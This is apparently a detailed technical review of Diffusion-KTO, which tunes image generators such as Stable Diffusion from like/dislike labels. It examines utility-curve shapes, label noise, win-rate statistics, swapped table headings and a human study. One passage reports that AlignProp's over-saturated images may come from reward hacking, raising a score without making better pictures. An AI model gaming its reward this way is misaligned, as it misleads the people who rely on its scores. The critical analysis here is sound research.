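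The other two experiments used small images and computed preferences. In one, the team steered a generator of 32-by-32-pixel butterflies towards a light grey. In the other, they trained a generator on rotated head scans and tuned it to produce upright ones. A network that predicts the angle of rotation took the place of human judges. In both experiments, the loss fell and the sample images moved in the intended direction. The team left realistic benchmarks for future work.

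The amount of computation is the main obstacle to using the method on a generator like Stable Diffusion. With 50 denoising steps and 128 trial completions at each, the simplest version needs about 163,000 passes through the network to make one picture, compared with 50 for ordinary sampling. Kawata and colleagues point to earlier work that trains a network to approximate the correction, which would avoid most of these passes but add another source of error.

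## Controlled tests of the value function's shape

Diffusion-KTO can run with any increasing utility function in place of the S-shaped one. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* keeps prospect theory's reference point but says it is unclear whether the theory's other assumptions about people apply to images. It therefore compares models trained with three different utility functions.

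### Three curves

In all three, $x$ is the reward measured from the reference point, with its sign reversed for undesirable images. It is positive when tuning has moved the model in the direction of the label and negative when tuning has moved it the other way. With a beta of 5,000 and a reference point of zero, an $x$ of 6 corresponds to a change of only 0.0012 in the squared error.

The slope of the curve sets how strongly an example affects training:

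$$\frac{d}{dx}\log\sigma(x)=1-\sigma(x),\qquad \frac{d}{dx}\,\sigma(x)=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big),\qquad \frac{d}{dx}\big[-\log\sigma(-x)\big]=\sigma(x)$$

| Utility | Name in the paper | Value at −6, 0, 6 | Slope at −6, 0, 6 | Examples it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\sigma(x)$, concave | Loss-averse | −6.002, −0.693, −0.002 | 0.998, 0.500, 0.002 | Those the model has learned |
| $\sigma(x)$, S-shaped | Kahneman-Tversky | 0.002, 0.500, 0.998 | 0.002, 0.250, 0.002 | Those it has learned and those it gets badly wrong |
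| $-\log\sigma(-x)$, convex | Risk-seeking | 0.002, 0.693, 6.002 | 0.002, 0.500, 0.998 | Those it gets badly wrong |

The concave curve weights an example at −6 about 400 times more than one at 6, and the convex curve does the reverse. The S-shaped curve's slope is the product of the other two slopes, so it is small at both ends. With the convex curve, training keeps changing the model on examples it has already learned. For an undesirable image, this means raising the denoising error without limit.

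When training starts, every example is at zero, where the S-shaped curve's gradient is half as large as those of the other two curves. The Adam optimiser largely cancels this difference because it rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients.

The paper misleadingly calls any concave utility function "loss-averse", where economists would say "risk-averse". The log-sigmoid is also loss-averse in the usual sense, but the sigmoid, which is named after Kahneman and Tversky, is not. The comparison therefore omits the curve that Kahneman and Tversky fitted to people's choices, which is both S-shaped and steeper for losses.

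### Points on a plane

The team first compared the utility functions on a toy problem. They trained small diffusion models on points from a Gaussian distribution centred at (0.5, 0.8) with a variance of 0.04. Desirable points came from a Gaussian centred at (0.3, 0.8) and undesirable points from one centred at (0.3, 0.6), each with a variance of 0.01. They fine-tuned a model with each utility function, then drew and plotted 3,500 points from each fine-tuned model.

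According to the paper, the model trained with the concave curve avoided the undesirable points so strongly that it drifted away from the desirable ones too. With the convex curve, the model behaved much as it did under SFT, staying near the desirable points but not avoiding all the undesirable ones. The S-shaped curve gave a good balance between staying near desirable points and avoiding undesirable ones.

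The curves' slopes offer a plausible explanation. Both labelled clouds lie to the left of the original one, so a model that moves left towards the desirable points also gets better at producing undesirable ones. Those undesirable points then have a negative $x$, where the concave curve is steep and the convex curve is nearly flat, so training with the concave curve pushes the model away from them much more strongly.

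The paper reports these results only as plots, with no measure of how close each model came to the desirable distribution or how many points landed among the undesirable ones. Matching the desirable distribution also conflicts with avoiding the undesirable points, because the two distributions overlap. If the variances apply to each coordinate, the two labelled centres are two standard deviations apart, and about 16% of the desirable points are closer to the undesirable centre. A model that matched the desirable distribution perfectly would produce the same share of points there.

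Moving a point above the desirable cloud makes it less likely to be an undesirable one. At a height of 0.8, a point is about 7 times as likely under the desirable distribution as under the undesirable one, and at 0.9 it is about 55 times as likely. A model that drifts upwards therefore imitates the desirable points less well but avoids the undesirable ones better. Whether the S-shaped result is the best depends on how much each goal counts, which the paper doesn't state.

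### Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The team also compared the three utility functions on real images, using the average PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts (3,500 by the paper's count). The S-shaped curve scored highest. This agrees with a result from language models, where replacing the S-shaped curve with a concave one removed most of KTO's advantage over DPO.

The image result is weaker evidence, though. The text doesn't give the size of the gaps or mention repeated runs, and PickScore was trained on the same dataset as the models it scored. The paper also doesn't mention retuning beta, gamma or the learning rate for each curve. If the team chose those settings with the S-shaped curve, the other two were at a disadvantage.

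The tests of beta, gamma and the labelling rule all used the same score. The looser labelling rule, under which a picture needs only one win to be labelled good, may have done better simply because it gives the model more good pictures to imitate.

Raising beta to 5,000, which improved results, also tests the curve's shape indirectly, because a larger beta makes the curve flatten sooner. With a beta of 2,000, the slope drops to a tenth of its maximum once the error is about 0.0018 from the middle of the curve, compared with 0.0007 at 5,000. The improvement may come from this earlier flattening, but it may also come from the larger beta keeping the tuned model closer to the reference.

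A single beta doesn't flatten the curve equally at every denoising step either. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) divided the steps into ten ranges and measured the implicit reward on 500 image pairs in each. The rewards were smaller at the early, noisy steps, which set a picture's content and layout, than at the later steps, which fill in texture. If Diffusion-KTO's rewards follow the same pattern, all three curves are almost straight at the early steps, and the S shape mostly affects the fine detail.

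Kang and colleagues trained more often on the noisy steps, increased the weight of the rewards there, and updated the reference model during training. On three sets of prompts, these changes together raised the average win rate over the untuned model by 1.1 to 2.2 points for Diffusion-KTO and by 7.6 to 13.3 points for Diffusion-DPO. The combined test doesn't show how much the correction for noisy steps contributed to either gain.

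### What a gamma of 0.8 means

The best value of gamma was 0.8, meaning that 80% of the training images come from the desirable set. As a group, desirable images therefore have four times the weight of undesirable ones. The desirable set is also much smaller, so the difference per image is larger:

$$\frac{0.8/237{,}530}{0.2/690{,}538}\approx 11.6$$

Training draws each desirable image about 11.6 times as often as each undesirable one. Other values of gamma would give the following weights.

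| Gamma | Weight of the desirable group relative to the undesirable group | Draws per desirable image relative to an undesirable one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26, the dataset's own proportions | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| 0.31, losses weighing 2.25 times as much as gains | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 to 0.60, the range recommended for KTO | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| 0.80, Diffusion-KTO | 4.0 | 11.6 |

This weighting reverses loss aversion by counting gains four times as much as losses. In the gambling experiments, losses counted about twice as much as gains. The weight is also well outside KTO's recommended range, although that range comes from work on language models.

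The paper justifies gamma with a different part of decision theory, in which expected utility depends on how likely a person believes each outcome to be. The team assumes that this belief depends only on whether the image is desirable, so gamma stands for the believed chance of a desirable image. Desirable images make up 25.6% of the data, and the weighting formula from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment gives a gain with that probability a decision weight of about 0.29. Raising that weight to 0.8 goes far beyond the distortion measured in the experiment.

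A simpler explanation is that much of the improvement comes from imitation, since many of the preferred pictures came from stronger generators. The model can learn only what to avoid from an undesirable image, and raising its denoising error on that image can damage its general ability to remove noise. With a gamma of 1, Diffusion-KTO would be SFT with weights that fade as the model learns each image. At 0.8 it is fairly close to that, and about one in six batches of eight images contains no undesirable images.

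### Simulated users

The team also tested whether binary labels could adapt the generator to one person's taste. They used two rules in place of real users:

- **A preference for red.** They took pictures and captions from Pick-a-Pic and increased the red channel. The reddened copies were desirable and the originals undesirable.
- **A preference for high aesthetic scores.** Pictures with a LAION aesthetic score of at least 7 were desirable, and all others were undesirable. This is a high bar, since Stable Diffusion 1.5's own pictures average about 5.3.

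They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set of labels and tracked the relevant score during training. The redness score was the average intensity of the red channel minus the average over all channels. The example pictures became redder with little change in content under the first rule, and gained detail, colour and texture under the second.

These experiments show that the labels can steer the generator, but they don't test the shape of the utility function, because the paper reports no runs with a different one or with SFT. SFT on reddened pictures would presumably also produce redder pictures. The rules are also a much easier source of labels than a real user, because they are always consistent and can label hundreds of thousands of pictures. The standard training run alone uses up to 80,000.

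### A later comparison that tested something else

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, appear to repeat the three-curve comparison, though they used the curves for a different purpose. They trained on a subset of Pick-a-Pic v2 and found that the "Kahneman-Tversky" curve achieved a higher PickScore than the "loss-averse" and "risk-seeking" ones. They describe this as consistent with the Diffusion-KTO result.

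Li and colleagues' method learns from pairs of images and, like Diffusion-DPO, weights each update according to how badly the model ranks the pair. In Diffusion-KTO, training maximises the value function, and the function's slope provides the weight. Li and colleagues instead used the value function itself as the weight, after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1.

The log-sigmoid objective produces a sigmoid weight, so the curve labelled "Kahneman-Tversky" in this experiment is ordinary Diffusion-DPO without its outer factor of beta. It corresponds to the "loss-averse" curve in the original comparison. All three weights grow as the model gets a pair more wrong, which makes all three objectives concave. An S-shaped objective would give almost no weight to badly misranked pairs, so the experiment never tested one.

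The highest PickScore came from a fourth option, a straight-line weight:

$$\text{weight}=0.2\,x+0.5,\quad\text{clipped to between } \eta \text{ and } 1$$

Here $x$ is positive when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and $\eta$ is a small minimum weight. A minimum of 0.01 worked best. It keeps the model learning a little from pairs it already ranks correctly. Li and colleagues argue that image generators need many small updates to refine detail, and that the sigmoid weight shrinks too soon. If they are right, the S-shaped curve has the same problem, because it also stops the model from learning from examples it has mastered.

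### Does the curve just discount bad labels?

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* suggests in an appendix that the S shape makes training more robust to noisy and contradictory preferences. The shape might therefore help for a reason unrelated to how people value pictures. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same argument for KTO, because an example that the model keeps getting wrong may be mislabelled. The concave curve, by contrast, pushes hardest on those examples.

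There is also a mathematical argument for the S-shaped curve's robustness. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $q$, and let $x$ be the example's position under the correct label. Its average value under the sigmoid is

$$(1-q)\,\sigma(x)+q\,\sigma(-x)=q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(x)$$

If 20% of labels are wrong, the average push is 60% as strong but has the same direction. Under the log-sigmoid, the average value peaks at $x=\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, where $q$ is the fraction of wrong labels. This is about 1.4 when 20% of labels are wrong. Beyond that point, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones and training lowers $x$.

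The argument uses only the curve's symmetry. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies symmetric losses using binary classification theory, and notes that an earlier sigmoid-based loss for noisy preferences is one of them.

Diffusion-KTO's gamma breaks the symmetry, however, because 80% of draws come from the desirable set. If the current labels were correct and 20% of them were flipped at random, that set would contain 328,132 pictures, of which 138,108, or 42%, would really be undesirable. About 34% of all draws would then push the model towards an undesirable picture, and only 18% would push it away from one. The two shares are equal when about 10% of labels are wrong. The model would still favour desirable pictures overall, but would no longer learn to avoid undesirable ones.

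Wrong labels clearly harm Diffusion-DPO, which uses the concave curve. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) flipped some of Pick-a-Pic's labels at random before tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5. The scores below are averages, and higher is better.

| Labels flipped | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 21.05 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 20.91 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 20.83 |
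| 30% | −0.05 | 20.72 |

The unflipped labels already contain disagreements. Zhang and colleagues showed one pair from the dataset to 25 people, and 18 of them preferred the picture the original user had rejected. They also point out that random flips are easier to describe than real disagreement, which depends on how hard the choice is and how good the pictures are.

Their remedy gives less weight to a pair when predictions from several training checkpoints of the model contradict its label or vary a lot. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, pairs that scored higher on this combined measure of disagreement and instability were more likely to have a flipped label. This supports using persistent disagreement as a sign of a bad label, although the test doesn't separate its effect from that of instability.

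Other recent work on diffusion models also treats bad labels as a separate problem. *DeDPO* (2026) corrects for errors in AI-supplied preference labels, and notes that earlier work on making DPO robust had focused on language models. *RoDiF* (2026) deals with diffusion models that control robots. It treats each preference as a constraint that rules out some model settings, so one wrong label can rule out the right settings.

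Ethayarajh and colleagues predict that DPO will work better than KTO when the preference data has little noise and few contradictions. They also describe the value function for gambles as "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". Both statements fit the noise explanation better than the idea that the curve captures human judgement.

An experiment could test whether the S-shaped curve helps by discounting wrong labels or by matching human psychology. It would train Diffusion-KTO with the S-shaped and concave curves on the same pictures while varying the share of wrong labels, as Zhang and colleagues did for Diffusion-DPO. If the S shape helps only by discounting wrong labels, its advantage should shrink as the labels get cleaner and disappear when none are wrong. The rule that labels pictures by their aesthetic score would provide a clean dataset.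 No person chose those labels, so any remaining advantage could not come from matching human psychology.

Testing two more curves would help show whether the sigmoid's advantage comes from discounting extreme examples or from matching human judgement. One is a straight line that becomes flat at both ends. Training with it would ignore the same extreme examples as the sigmoid, but without the gradual bend, so it should do as well as the sigmoid if only the discounting matters. The other is an S-shaped curve that is steeper for losses, as in the gambling experiments. It should do better than the sigmoid on human labels if the match with human judgement matters. Each curve would need its own tuned beta and learning rate, gamma would have to give every picture the same weight, and people would have to judge the results. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

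## The original comparison with other tuning methods

The Diffusion-KTO team published its own comparison in 2024, in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*. The team evaluated tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five scoring models and a small human study, and ran a shorter test on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The preprint and the later conference paper report different numbers. The figures below are from the conference paper except where noted.

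### The baselines

The team compared Diffusion-KTO with the untuned generator and five other tuned versions of it. They trained three of these themselves: ordinary SFT on the preferred images, conditional SFT, and D3PO, for which they ran its developers' published code. Conditional SFT puts "good image" or "bad image" before each prompt and trains on both kinds of picture with the plain noise-prediction loss. The team downloaded the other two, Diffusion-DPO and AlignProp, as finished models. AlignProp passes gradients from a scoring model back through the denoising steps to train the generator to score higher.

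Conditional SFT is a useful baseline because it learns from the same single-image labels as Diffusion-KTO but has no value function or reference point. AlignProp is a weak baseline because the downloaded model scores below the untuned generator on aesthetics, PickScore and CLIP. The preprint suggests that AlignProp's over-saturated pictures come from reward hacking, where a generator learns to raise a score without making better pictures.

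The Diffusion-DPO model was downloaded, so a different team had chosen its training settings. The Diffusion-KTO team chose their own settings based on average PickScore on the HPS v2 prompts, then evaluated on the same prompts. The results on those prompts, especially the PickScore results, are therefore somewhat biased in Diffusion-KTO's favor.

### Win rates on Pick-a-Pic prompts

Each method generated five images for every prompt in the Pick-a-Pic test set. The team scored the images and compared Diffusion-KTO's median-scoring image with the one from each other method. The table gives the share of prompts on which Diffusion-KTO's image scored higher, with recalculated 95% intervals.

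| Scoring model | Against untuned SD 1.5 | Against SFT | Against Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics | 86.0 ± 3.0 | 56.4 ± 4.3 | 74.2 ± 3.8 |
| PickScore | 85.2 ± 3.1 | 72.8 ± 3.9 | 61.8 ± 4.3 |
| ImageReward | 87.2 ± 2.9 | 64.8 ± 4.2 | 78.4 ± 3.6 |
| CLIP | 62.0 ± 4.3 | 64.8 ± 4.2 | 53.2 ± 4.4 |
| HPS v2 | 62.0 ± 4.3 | 54.6 ± 4.4 | 51.6 ± 4.4 |

The published intervals are less than half as wide because they were calculated as if there were 2,500 independent comparisons. Each method generated 2,500 images, five for each of 500 prompts, but taking the median leaves only one comparison per prompt, or 500 in total.

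The win rates themselves suggest 500 comparisons, because all 30 on this test set end in an even digit. With 500, each prompt accounts for 0.2 percentage points, so the last digit must be even. With 2,500, about two in five win rates would end in an odd digit after rounding.

The correction matters most for CLIP. The published interval for the win rate over Diffusion-DPO is 53.2 ± 1.96, which would put Diffusion-KTO narrowly ahead. With 500 comparisons, the interval is 53.2 ± 4.4, which is compatible with no difference. The large leads on aesthetics and ImageReward are still well outside the margin of error.

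Comparing medians also makes the win rates higher than they would be for someone who generates a single picture. The median of five scores varies less than a single score, so the better method wins more of the comparisons, even when its advantage is small. If scores follow a normal distribution and one method has the same advantage on every prompt, a 60% win rate for single images becomes about 68% for medians.

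Even the corrected intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A second training run with the same settings could give a different model, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

All 25 win rates that both the preprint and the conference paper report for this test set changed between the two versions, by as much as 7.8 points, and 21 rose. The team may have evaluated a different model. The preprint describes training on 16 graphics cards and the conference paper on four, with the same number of images per card and the same number of iterations. The file history on the team's *diffusion-kto* model page on Hugging Face also shows an update to the network a few months after the first upload.

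### Two interchanged columns

In the table above, Diffusion-KTO clearly beats Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward and ties with it on HPS v2. The text of the conference paper instead claims a significant win on HPS v2 and comparable results on the metrics it doesn't name, which include ImageReward.

That claim came from the preprint, whose table has the same two columns with the headings swapped, giving 74.2% for HPS v2 and 49.2% for ImageReward. The team seems to have corrected the headings without updating the sentence. The preprint's abstract already claimed better results than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward, which makes sense only with the later headings.

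The conference paper also has a table of average scores, in which the "ImageReward" and "HPS v2" headings appear to be swapped. The untuned generator averages 0.333 under "ImageReward" and 0.102 under "HPS v2". *ImageReward* reports an average of 0.1058 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts from real users, so the 0.102 is almost certainly the ImageReward score. A third table, which breaks Diffusion-KTO's scores down by picture style, is consistent with this, as its ImageReward values run from 0.47 to 0.80 and its HPS values from 0.33 to 0.37.

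AlignProp's results help show which win rates belong to which score. On the scale that looks like ImageReward, AlignProp averages 0.195 and the untuned generator 0.102, so Diffusion-KTO should beat AlignProp less often than it beats the untuned generator. It does in the main table's ImageReward column, where it wins 84.4% of the time against AlignProp and 87.2% against the untuned generator. In the HPS v2 column, it wins 90.2% against AlignProp and only 62.0% against the untuned generator, which fits the other scale, where AlignProp scores far below the untuned generator. So the main table's headings are probably right, and the table of averages and the sentence in the text are probably wrong.

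Even with the headings corrected, the HPS v2 results are doubtful. Apart from AlignProp's 0.278, the averages run from 0.333 for the untuned generator to 0.342 for Diffusion-KTO, which is high for HPS v2. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), which proposes a modification of Diffusion-DPO, reports an HPS score of 0.269 and a CLIP score of 0.336 for the Diffusion-DPO model on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The original comparison lists 0.339 under "HPS v2" for the same method, which is much closer to that CLIP score. The "HPS v2" win rates are also close to the CLIP win rates, differing by at most 3.5 points against any baseline on the HPS v2 prompts. The team may have computed a second CLIP score by mistake, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm or rule this out.

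This leaves ImageReward as the only scoring model in the comparison that clearly learned from other people's choices between generated images.

### Other prompts and a second generator

The team repeated the evaluation on the HPS v2 prompts, which cover animation, concept art, paintings and photographs, and on PartiPrompts, a collection written to test a broad range of abilities. According to *FestDPO*, the HPS v2 set has 3,200 prompts and PartiPrompts has 1,632.

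On both prompt sets, Diffusion-KTO beat the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every score, but by less than on Pick-a-Pic. Its win rates on aesthetics, PickScore and ImageReward were between 74% and 78% on the HPS v2 prompts and between 66% and 75% on PartiPrompts. Its win rates on the CLIP and HPS v2 scores were between 52% and 54%. Diffusion-KTO therefore only slightly improves how well pictures match their prompts when the prompts come from outside Pick-a-Pic.

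On the HPS v2 prompts, Diffusion-KTO's lead over SFT was slightly larger on aesthetics (a 60.1% win rate) but smaller on every other score. It won 66.6% of comparisons on PickScore, 54.5% on ImageReward and 51.9% on HPS v2. Against conditional SFT, it won 64.7% on PickScore and no more than 55.3% on any other score. On aesthetics, conditional SFT was level with Diffusion-KTO on all three prompt sets, and slightly ahead in the preprint.

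The team also applied Diffusion-KTO to Stable Diffusion 2.1 without changing any settings. For this test, they trained the Diffusion-DPO model themselves with its official code. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO on each generator.

| Generator and prompts | Aesthetics | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
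| SD 1.5, HPS v2 prompts | 63.9 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| SD 1.5, PartiPrompts | 66.2 | 52.7 | 56.4 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| SD 2.1, Pick-a-Pic | 63.8 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| SD 2.1, HPS v2 prompts | 65.8 | 71.4 | 67.3 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| SD 2.1, PartiPrompts | 66.0 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 49.2 | 44.7 |

Diffusion-DPO is ahead in nine of the 30 comparisons, all on CLIP or HPS v2. With one comparison per prompt, five of these leads are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they are CLIP on the HPS v2 prompts and HPS v2 on PartiPrompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, they are HPS v2 on all three prompt sets. The paper describes such results as comparable performance.

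With both generators, Diffusion-KTO's pictures score higher than Diffusion-DPO's on looks and on the two scores most clearly trained on human choices. They match the prompt about as well, or slightly worse. Because this pattern holds across both generators, it is more credible than any single win rate. The result on Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes it less likely that the advantage comes only from the downloaded Diffusion-DPO model's settings, although the paper doesn't describe how carefully the team tuned Diffusion-DPO for the newer generator.

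### How much SFT achieves by itself

Win rates don't show how far apart two methods are, so the average scores are also useful. These are for the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, with the ImageReward and HPS v2 headings corrected.

| Method | Aesthetics | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD 1.5 | 5.281 | 20.387 | 0.102 | 31.364 | 0.333 |
| AlignProp | 5.106 | 19.123 | 0.195 | 26.932 | 0.278 |
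| D3PO | 5.326 | 20.413 | 0.143 | 31.350 | 0.333 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.380 | 20.785 | 0.293 | 31.673 | 0.339 |
| SFT | 5.499 | 20.664 | 0.485 | 31.377 | 0.336 |
| Conditional SFT | 5.527 | 20.713 | 0.488 | 31.448 | 0.335 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 5.527 | 20.908 | 0.623 | 31.781 | 0.342 |

Plain SFT achieves 89% of Diffusion-KTO's improvement over the untuned generator on aesthetics, 74% on ImageReward, 53% on PickScore and almost none of it on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Diffusion-KTO therefore adds the most over SFT on PickScore and CLIP.

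SFT also scores higher than Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics and ImageReward, the two scores on which Diffusion-KTO leads Diffusion-DPO by the most. SFT alone accounts for 0.192 of the 0.330 lead in average ImageReward and 0.119 of the 0.147 lead in aesthetics.

This supports the suspicion that much of the advantage over Diffusion-DPO comes from imitating good pictures. Diffusion-KTO draws 80% of its training images from the desirable set, so it does far more direct imitation than Diffusion-DPO, which learns only from the difference between two images. The prospect-theory curve and the undesirable images may each contribute to the rest. The comparison doesn't include a version of Diffusion-DPO with some SFT mixed in, which would have been a revealing baseline.

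### The human study

The team recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They drew 100 prompts at random from the HPS v2 collection, 25 from each of its four styles. Judges saw a prompt and two pictures, one from Diffusion-KTO and one from another method, and had to choose one. They didn't know which methods they were comparing, and the team randomised which picture appeared on the left. The instructions suggested criteria such as detail, art quality, fidelity to the prompt and freedom from defects like extra limbs.

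Judges preferred Diffusion-KTO to the untuned generator 75% of the time, to SFT 72% and to Diffusion-DPO 69%. The paper reports a total of 300 human responses, which could mean 300 across the whole study (one per prompt in each of the three comparisons) or 300 per comparison (three per prompt).

| Compared with | Diffusion-KTO's win rate | 95% interval, 100 responses each | 95% interval, 300 responses each |
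|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD 1.5 | 75% | 66.5–83.5% | 70.1–79.9% |
| SFT | 72% | 63.2–80.8% | 66.9–77.1% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 69% | 59.9–78.1% | 63.8–74.2% |

The intervals in the last column are somewhat too narrow, because three judges' verdicts on the same pair of images aren't independent. All three win rates are still well above 50%. The study is too small to rank the baselines against each other, and the judges never compared Diffusion-DPO with SFT directly.

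This is the paper's best evidence for Diffusion-KTO. It avoids the problems with scoring models, and the win rate over SFT suggests that people notice something beyond the effect of imitation. That win rate is higher than under any scoring model on the HPS v2 prompts, where the highest was 66.6%, but with 100 responses the difference could be due to chance.

The 75% and 69% figures were already in the preprint, but the automatic results changed between versions. If the team trained a new model in between, the judges in those two comparisons may have seen pictures from the old one.

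Three quarters of the prompts also ask for animation, concept art or paintings. Diffusion-KTO's aesthetic and ImageReward scores are higher for all three styles than for photographs. The team attributes these differences to Pick-a-Pic's users, who favour artistic prompts. But those scores are only for the tuned model, so they don't show whether tuning helped photographs less. The human results aren't broken down by style.

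The judges hadn't written the prompts, so they couldn't say which picture was closer to what the user had wanted. No human judge compared Diffusion-KTO with conditional SFT, the baseline that uses the same labels.

### Shared training data and converted labels

PickScore was trained on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, and Diffusion-KTO on the second. Kirstain and colleagues kept the training and test prompts separate, so PickScore was not trained on the test prompts. The test is still circular because the training labels for PickScore and Diffusion-KTO came from the same app.

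Some independent evidence supports PickScore as a judge. Kirstain and colleagues ranked nine generators by PickScore and by human votes on everyday captions, and found a correlation of 0.917 between the two rankings. But those generators existed before the dataset was public, so the result is weaker evidence of how well PickScore judges a generator tuned on data from the same source as PickScore's training data.

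The ImageReward experiments show that a score can rise much more than human preference does. ImageReward's developers picked the best of 64 images for each prompt, once by ImageReward and once by PickScore. The ImageReward picks had an average ImageReward of 1.34, compared with 0.70 for the PickScore picks. Yet people preferred the ImageReward picks to the baseline generator's images only slightly more often than they did the PickScore picks, 73.3% of the time against 72.2%. Diffusion-KTO never trains directly on a score, so its advantage under PickScore should be smaller, but of the same kind.

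The results look consistent with that. On all three prompt sets, Diffusion-KTO's win rates over both SFT and conditional SFT are highest under PickScore. The problem is less serious in the comparison with Diffusion-DPO, because that model learned from the same dataset and should benefit similarly.

The other limitation is that the team made every label in this evaluation from choices between two images, rather than collecting likes and dislikes. The method's main selling point is that it can learn from such binary feedback, which the paper argues is easy to collect and already plentiful on social media platforms.

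The experiment therefore shows that a generator can learn from comparisons after the pairing has been removed. Real likes would differ from this data. People would judge each picture by itself, many would click only when they felt strongly, and a picture without a like might be one that few people had seen. On a social media platform, a like may also be for the person who posted the picture or for its subject. The team's simulated users don't test the method on real likes either, because fixed rules supplied their labels.

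### Images flagged as unsafe

Pick-a-Pic contains some sexual and otherwise inappropriate material. Kirstain and colleagues filtered prompts by a list of phrases and banned some users, but acknowledge that such prompts and images remain. The Diffusion-KTO team therefore ran an automatic CLIP-based safety checker on each model's images.

| Model | Flagged on Pick-a-Pic prompts | Flagged on HPS v2 prompts |
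|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD 1.5 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Diffusion-KTO | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.8% | 1.3% |

Diffusion-KTO produced about 23% more flagged pictures than the untuned generator on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, an increase the team calls marginal. If the checker was run on one picture per prompt, the difference is only five pictures (27 against 22) and could easily be chance. Even with five pictures per prompt, the increase would be within the margin of error.

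Both tuned models had higher rates than the untuned one on both sets of prompts, so a small real increase is plausible. The increase also appears with Diffusion-DPO, so the likely cause is the dataset the two tuned models share. A developer could reduce the risk by removing unsafe images before training or, with Diffusion-KTO, by labelling them undesirable regardless of users' preferences, but the team tested neither method.

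## Comparisons run by other research groups

Later papers on tuning image generators often use Diffusion-KTO as a baseline for a new method. The researchers want their new method to win, so their claims for it need the same caution as the Diffusion-KTO team's claims for Diffusion-KTO. But they usually measure Diffusion-DPO too, and they gain little if one older method beats the other. Their results are therefore more trustworthy for comparing Diffusion-KTO with Diffusion-DPO than for comparing either with the new method.

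### Three rival methods

Kang and colleagues keep the existing losses but change how training uses them, mainly by updating the reference model, which normally stays frozen. As the tuned model moves away from a frozen reference, the curve in the loss flattens and training slows. They therefore copy the tuned model into the reference every 32, 64 or 128 steps, which resets the implicit rewards to zero. With no limit on these updates, the generator lost its ability to make plausible pictures. The team therefore uses a small sample of preferred images to track how much the reference model's denoising error has changed since the start, and stops updating the reference once the change passes a threshold.

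Two smaller changes address the noisy steps, where the implicit rewards are small. Training visits those steps more often, and it multiplies the reward by

$$1+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{norm}\big(1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}\big)$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise at step $t$, "norm" rescales the values across steps, and $\alpha$ is 1 or 2. Most of the benefit came from updating the reference. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, this alone raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate over the untuned generator from 69.4% to 76.8%. Visiting the noisy steps more often lowered it to 67.8% when used alone, and all three changes together gave 78.8%.

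Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, train only on good pictures, which they call expert demonstrations. They object to Diffusion-KTO's undesirable set because the model may learn the wrong thing from it. For example, if many disliked pictures happen to show cats, the model may learn to avoid cats. A preference pair largely prevents this because both pictures were generated from the same prompt. Pick-a-Pic also limits the problem for Diffusion-KTO, since most of its prompts have both preferred and rejected pictures, but likes collected from a website would not have this balance.

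Their method, Diffusion-DRO, minimises

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\text{copy}}(x'_t)-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t)\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy version of a demonstration, and $x'_t$ is a half-finished picture from a recent copy of the model. The first term is ordinary SFT, and the second is supposed to push the model away from its own current output. Training also stops using an example once the model has improved enough on it.

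The second term may do less than the team intends. In all their experiments, they refresh the copy after every update, so the copy and the model are identical when the next step begins. The squared difference between their predictions is then zero, and so is its gradient. Unless the code differs from the published algorithm, the method is therefore SFT with a stopping rule, which skips a demonstration once the model's improvement on it exceeds its drift from the reference model by a small margin. This could still beat plain SFT by preventing overfitting, which is a real danger with the 500 demonstrations the team used.

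Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, use Diffusion-DPO's loss but give each picture in a pair its own caption. They argue that a rejected picture often matches the prompt badly, so the prompt misleads the network when it predicts that picture's noise. Their method, DCPO, uses the vision-language model LLaVA to caption both pictures, and the main version then rewords the rejected picture's caption with a paraphrasing program. LLaVA's captions average 32 tokens, versus 16 for the original prompts, so the network also gets more information about each picture.

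### Diffusion-KTO against Diffusion-DPO

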